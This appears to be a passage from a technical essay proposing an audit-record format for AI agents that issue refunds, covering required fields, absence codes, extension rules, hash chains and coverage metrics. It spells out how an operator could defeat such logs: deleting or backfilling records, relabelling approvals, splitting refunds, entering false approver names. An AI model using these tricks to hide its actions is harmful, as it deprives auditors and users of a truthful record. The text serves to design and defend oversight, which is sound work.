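*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) explains that extension points also tend to fail if people rarely use them. For example, when a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the name of the site. The designers of that message left room for other types of name, but nobody standardised one. Programs now handle the message so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding any. New record types in the domain name system were unusable for years, so people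 put their data into a free-text type, much as security vendors did with syslog.

Email has had far less trouble with unfamiliar fields. Every mail program has to process header fields to deliver a message, and new ones appear so often that developers soon notice if a program can't handle them.

If a format changes too rarely for that, software can imitate change. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes how to do this for secure connections. A server with a bug may reject any option it doesn't recognise, but nobody notices while browsers send only familiar ones. Browsers can therefore add meaningless options, picked at random from a reserved list. A faulty server then fails at once, before many others have the same bug. Benjamin compares the problem to a joint rusted shut, hence the name. According to Thomson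 and Pauly, the technique has exposed some faults in TLS, but nobody has proved that it works more generally.

Another problem is that temporary names can become permanent. Brian Harvey suggested in 1975 that engineers start purely local names with an X, and "X-" later became a common mark for experimental fields. Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham (2012), in *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols*, explain why this failed. Once programs relied on `x-gzip`, a label for compressed data, newer programs had to accept it alongside the official `gzip`. They advise anyone inventing a name to assume it could come into general use.

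This advice can keep a format usable, but offers little protection against a company that wants its records to be useless. Thomson and Pauly generally assume that nobody is obstructing a protocol on purpose.

### Seven required fields

The smallest valid record of Maria's refund could look like this:

```
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "time": "2026-10-14T09:30:02.114Z",
  "agent": "helpdesk.hotels.example",
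  "task": "9c1e7a40b2d84f6f8a35d07be1c2946d",
  "call": "5f3ad1c07e82b946",
  "action": "refund",
  "outcome": "ok"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Why it costs the emitter little |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | Version of the record format | The library always writes the same value |
| `time` | When the software wrote the record | It comes from the computer's clock |
| `agent` | Which agent acted | The site sets it once |
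| `task` | The trace ID of the whole job | Tracing software already creates it |
| `call` | The ID of this one request | The traceparent header already contains it |
| `action` | What the agent did | The software needs the tool's name to run it |
| `outcome` | What happened | The software has to check this anyway |

Without spaces, the record is 186 bytes. A million such records a day would fill about 68 GB in a year, which would cost less than $2 a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month.

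The payment service receives the `task` and `call` values in the traceparent header, so it can log them too, and an auditor can later match the two records. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly propose in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the user, the agent and the service each keep records with a shared trace identifier. They warn that several services could use the same identifier to piece together a user's activity, and suggest using a separate identifier for each service when nobody needs to link their records.

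The agent's software writes one record before it requests the refund, with the outcome `started`, and another when it gets a reply, with `ok` or `failed`. If a check stops the refund, the software writes `blocked`. If the software crashes before it writes the second record, only the `started` record remains, and an auditor knows to check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

Sharif (2026) made a similar change to *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging standard. Under the March 2026 draft, a company could write its whole log after the agent had acted and still conform, even though such a log can't show that any check came before the action. The August version requires a field stating whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

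That version has twelve mandatory fields. One is the hash of the previous record, and another rates how well others can verify the agent's identity, from L0 to L4. A programmer must build a hash chain before producing the first valid log, although Sharif describes the mandatory fields as minimal. None of the twelve identifies the person or company the agent works for. Another draft, Stone's *AIVS* (2026), proposes a smaller format with six fields and about 200 bytes.

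The seven fields don't use OpenTelemetry's names, such as `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.conversation.id`, because those names may still change and a company that keeps records for years needs stable ones. The standard's maintainers could publish a table to translate between the two sets of names.

The seven fields also leave out who approved the refund. The agent's software often doesn't have that information, and if the standard required a name, many programmers would probably make the software send the same name every time.

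### Optional groups and reasons for absence

Two optional groups of fields cover the agent's authority and the details of the refund:

```
  "authority.principal": "hotels.example",
  "authority.requested_by": "customer-881",
  "authority.approved_by": {"absent": "not_applicable"},
  "authority.limit": "200.00 EUR",
  "refund.amount": "120.00 EUR",
  "refund.reason": {"absent": "withheld"}
```

The principal is the party whose money or authority the agent uses. Here the principal is the booking site, even though Maria made the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample record uses a single field, `on_behalf_of`. That name could be as ambiguous as syslog's private `onBehalfOf` fields, so two fields with written definitions are safer.

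The site can leave any of these fields without a value, but it has to give a reason:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `not_applicable` | No value could be correct here | Refunds of up to €200 need no approval |
| `withheld` | The site has the value but isn't sharing it | Maria cancelled because of an illness |
| `unknown` | A value should exist, but the software doesn't have it | A manager approved the refund by phone |

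Syslog's dash could mean any of the three. If a site's software can't supply a group at all, the site can write one code for the whole group, which takes a programmer a single line.

Health records already use codes that explain why a value is missing. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging medical data, distinguishes between a patient who declined to answer and one whom nobody asked. It also has a code, `unsupported`, for a system that can't supply the value. A record with only three codes loses that last distinction, but an auditor can recover most of it, because software that can't record approvals will write `unknown` every time.

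A code can reveal the information it is meant to hide. HL7 warns that using `masked`, its code for hidden information, may breach confidentiality. If the booking site withheld the reason only for medical cancellations, every `withheld` would reveal that the cancellation was medical. The site should withhold the reason for all refunds or for none.

An auditor can check some codes against other fields. For example, if refunds above €200 need approval, `not_applicable` is plausible in the approver field for a €120 refund but not for a €900 one.

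### Rules for adding and changing fields

All fields, required or optional, belong in one list of name-value pairs, as in an email header. A collector then reads old and new fields with the same code, so the mechanism for adding fields stays in use.

A collector stores every field it receives and never rejects a record because of a field it doesn't recognise. Carpenter and colleagues point out that silently ignoring a field can be dangerous where security is involved, since the sender can't tell whether the receiver supports it. Some protocols therefore let the sender mark a field as mandatory, like a critical field in a certificate. But a collector that rejected an agent's record over such a field could lose evidence, so it's better to keep the record and send the booking site a daily count of the fields the collector didn't recognise.

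A company names a private field by putting its own domain name, reversed, before the field's name, as in `example.hotels.desk`. As with syslog's private names, the company doesn't need anyone's permission. Nobody uses a prefix such as `x_` to mark a name as temporary.

A private field can get a shared name once two companies send it with the same meaning and a third company's collector uses it. The maintainers add the shared name to a public register as provisional within two weeks and make it permanent after a year. The two-week limit is short because Carpenter and colleagues report that people who face long delays give up and pick their own values. During the provisional year, emitters send both the private and shared names, as they did when OpenTelemetry renamed its HTTP attributes. If the maintainers change the field's meaning during review, programs must not treat the two names as equivalent,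 because Saint-Andre and colleagues warn that doing so can cause security problems.

Version numbers have two parts. A change from 1.0 to 1.1 may only add fields or values, so a 1.0 collector can still read the record. Version 2.0 may change existing meanings, so a 1.0 collector stores the record without interpreting it and alerts its operator. The first version has to explain these rules. Carpenter and colleagues call the version field in MIME, the standard for email attachments, "little more than a decoration". MIME's designers gave little guidance on what to do with a new version number.

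Emitters also add a meaningless field to some records. The maintainers reserve 50 ordinary-looking names for this, such as `lantern_code`, and promise never to give them a meaning. Because the names look ordinary, a programmer can't easily filter them out, but an investigator puzzled by one can look it up. Benjamin suggests keeping the choice fixed for a whole software release to make faults easier to find. A faulty collector then fails every time, so nobody mistakes the failure for a temporary glitch.

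### An old collector reads a new record

Suppose version 1.2 adds a field for the agent that delegated the job and adds a new outcome, `partial`, for partial refunds. The booking site upgrades its agent but not its collector, which still runs version 1.0.

| In the new record | What the 1.0 collector does |
|---|---|
| `version` is `1.2` | Continues, because the number still starts with 1 |
| `time`, `agent`, `task`, `call` and `action` | Reads them as before |
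| `outcome` is `partial` | Counts the refund as neither a success nor a failure |
| `authority.delegated_by` | Stores it and reports it as unrecognised |
| `example.hotels.desk` | Stores it and reports it as unrecognised |
| `lantern_code` | Stores it and reports it as unrecognised |

The new value in `outcome` is the most likely to cause trouble. If the collector was carelessly written to treat every value except `failed` as a success, it would report that Maria got all her money back. Thomson and Pauly mention that some TLS software broke in a similar way when a familiar field contained a new value.

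When the site upgrades its collector, the new one can interpret the fields that the old one stored. It can also use the version number to avoid counting `authority.delegated_by` as missing from a 1.0 record, which predates that field.

### Sequence numbers and a hash chain

One more optional group makes deletions easier to detect. The field `chain.seq` numbers the records of a task from 1, and `chain.prev` contains the hash of the record before. Sharif uses the same method, with the standard hash function SHA-256:

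prev(N) = SHA-256(record N − 1).

Before hashing a record, the software has to put it into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order, because otherwise two programs could compute different hashes from the same data. A collector that dropped an unfamiliar field would also change the hash, which is another reason to store every field.

Maria's refund might produce these five records, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

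| `chain.seq` | Event | `chain.prev` | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up booking, `ok` | None | `7c1e` |
| 2 | Look up refund policy, `ok` | `7c1e` | `b209` |
| 3 | Refund, `started` | `b209` | `e45a` |
| 4 | Refund, `ok` | `e45a` | `13fd` |
| 5 | Email to Maria, `ok` | `13fd` | `9a60` |

Now suppose that the site wants to hide the refund.

| What the site does | Gap in the numbers? | Broken link in the chain? |
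|---|---|---|
| Deletes records 3 and 4 | Yes, from 2 to 5 | Yes, since no remaining record has the hash `13fd` |
| Also renumbers record 5 as 3 | No | Yes |
| Also changes that record's `chain.prev` to `b209` | No | No |
| Deletes records 3, 4 and 5 | No | No |
| Deletes all five | No | No |
| Never records the refund at all | No | No |

Someone outside the site can detect the third, fourth and fifth of these tricks by keeping a copy of the final hash, `9a60`, which the altered log can no longer produce. Every hour, the site could combine the latest hashes of all its tasks into a single 32-byte hash and send it to the payment service or a public append-only log. This adds up to 768 bytes a day. The outside copy doesn't help with records the site deletes before the next hourly hash.

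Sharif recommends ending every session with a closing record that includes a count of the session's records, which helps reveal deletions at the end. If the site deletes the closing record too, the log looks as though a crash cut it short, and an auditor can at least ask about the crash.

Hash chains make it awkward to erase personal data, because any change to a record breaks its link to the next one. Sharif replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the old hash, so a program checking the chain can accept the break. But a company could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing refund, and the old hash doesn't protect the tombstone's description of the erased record from tampering.

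A simpler solution would be to keep Maria's details in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. The site could then erase the details without changing the chain. The hash would also have to cover a long random number, stored and erased with the details. Otherwise someone who knew all the other details could find the amount by trying every possibility, and there are only 100,000 amounts in whole cents up to €1,000.

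As with signed syslog, none of this reveals a refund that the software never recorded. If the refund were left out, the email to Maria would be record 3, with a valid link to record 2. Sharif acknowledges that an agent writing its own log could leave things out, and recommends a separate recorder for agents with stronger forms of identity. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, likewise wants an audit log that the audited party can't forge. Kühlewind and Birkholz also call for an independent auditing service, but admit that their design doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

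### Measuring coverage

The payment service's own records can show what the agent's log lacks. Suppose that in one month payment services count 10,000 refund calls from the agent, and the agent's log contains 9,400 of them. Coverage is

9,400 / 10,000 = 94%.

An auditor has to match individual calls by `task` and `call`, not just compare totals. If 200 of the 9,400 logged calls had no counterpart at the payment services, the log would contain only 9,200 of the refunds the services counted, and coverage would be 92%. The unmatched 200 could be requests that never arrived or records that somebody invented.

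The missing refunds may also differ from the rest. If the 10,000 refunds totaled €1.5 million and the 600 missing ones made up €600,000 of that, the log would cover 94% of the refunds but only 60% of the money.

The site could raise its coverage without recording any of the missing refunds. If the agent also made 90,000 harmless balance enquiries and logged every one, coverage of all calls would be

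(9,400 + 90,000) / (10,000 + 90,000) = 99.4%.

An auditor can prevent this by measuring each type of action separately. It's harder to catch a site that issues its doubtful refunds through an employee's account, because the payment service then doesn't count them as the agent's. Measured coverage could then be 100% even though the log omits the refunds that matter most.

The site could also wait for the payment service's monthly statement and copy the missing refunds into its log. Coverage would again be 100%, although nobody had recorded those refunds when they were issued. The hourly hashes would reveal the late entries if someone outside the site had kept them.

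Publishing coverage figures, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does with error rates, would put pressure on careless companies. It would also give dishonest ones more reason to use these tricks.

### Counting usable values

A log with high coverage can still be nearly empty. The approver field in the 9,400 logged refunds might contain the following:

| Content of `authority.approved_by` | Refunds |
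|---|---|
| `not_applicable` | 7,000 |
| A value | 1,800 |
| `withheld` | 360 |
| `unknown` | 240 |

A program that only checked for blanks would report that the field was 100% full. A better measure leaves out the 7,000 refunds that needed no approval and counts only values that identify someone. If 300 of the 1,800 values are placeholders such as "admin" or "system", the fill rate is

1,500 / (9,400 − 7,000) = 62.5%.

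That figure still excludes the 600 refunds missing from the log. If all of them needed approval, the rate would fall to 1,500 / 3,000, or 50%. They averaged €1,000 each, so most of them probably needed approval.

The easiest way to game the fill rate is to relabel missing approvals as `not_applicable`. If the site did this for all 600 refunds marked `withheld` or `unknown`, the rate would rise to 1,500 / 1,800, or 83%. An auditor could catch this by comparing the amounts with the limit, unless the site also wrote a false limit. The site could also make `not_applicable` accurate by splitting a €900 refund into five refunds of €180, each below the limit. An auditor would have to look for repeated refunds on one booking to find these.

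The site could also write a real manager's name in every record. No calculation on the log can distinguish that from a genuine approval, but an auditor can pick refunds at random and ask the managers about them. If 10% of the approvals are false, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96,

or 96%. This works only if the managers remember and tell the truth.

### Should a law require the fields?

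A sceptic could object that companies will leave optional fields empty unless the law requires them to fill them in. A company that pays refunds without approval has an obvious reason to record the approval as `unknown`, and a voluntary standard allows this. Absence codes make it possible to measure how much information is missing, but they don't make companies supply it.

Thaler and Aboba partly support the sceptic. They list government incentives among the ways to get a protocol started, citing mandated cryptographic algorithms and a Japanese programme that paid for the adoption of IPv6, the successor to IPv4. They think such strategies often succeed, but give no figures for the Japanese programme. They also suggest allowing five to ten years before calling a typical protocol a failure, which is a long time to wait when agents can already move money.

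The usual reply is that early mandates freeze poor designs, and this could easily happen to agent records now. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a fourth draft alongside those by Sharif, Stone and Hood, and all four appeared in 2026. Sharif changed the mandatory fields within five months. A law that copied the March version would have accepted logs written entirely after the event, and legislators could have taken years to correct it. US brokers, for example, had to use unalterable storage from 1997 until the SEC's alternative took effect in 2023.

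This is a good argument against writing field names into a law, but a weaker one against requiring a result. A law could require companies to show who approved any refund above a certain amount and leave the format to them, much as the FDA's rule on audit trails does. It would also have to give auditors access to the payment service's count of refunds, because otherwise a company could comply while leaving some refunds out of its records.

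Payment networks could tighten the standard without waiting for a law by writing a profile, which adapts a protocol's requirements to a particular setting. Carpenter and colleagues think profiles can be useful if they make requirements stricter but harmful if they remove requirements. A network's profile could require a named approver for every refund over €200, while companies elsewhere could still write `unknown`. The network could then refuse incomplete records without violating the general standard.

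A stricter profile would also make it more tempting to enter a false name, because truthfully entering `unknown` would stop the refund. The network can check the amount against its own records but would have to ask the manager about the approval.
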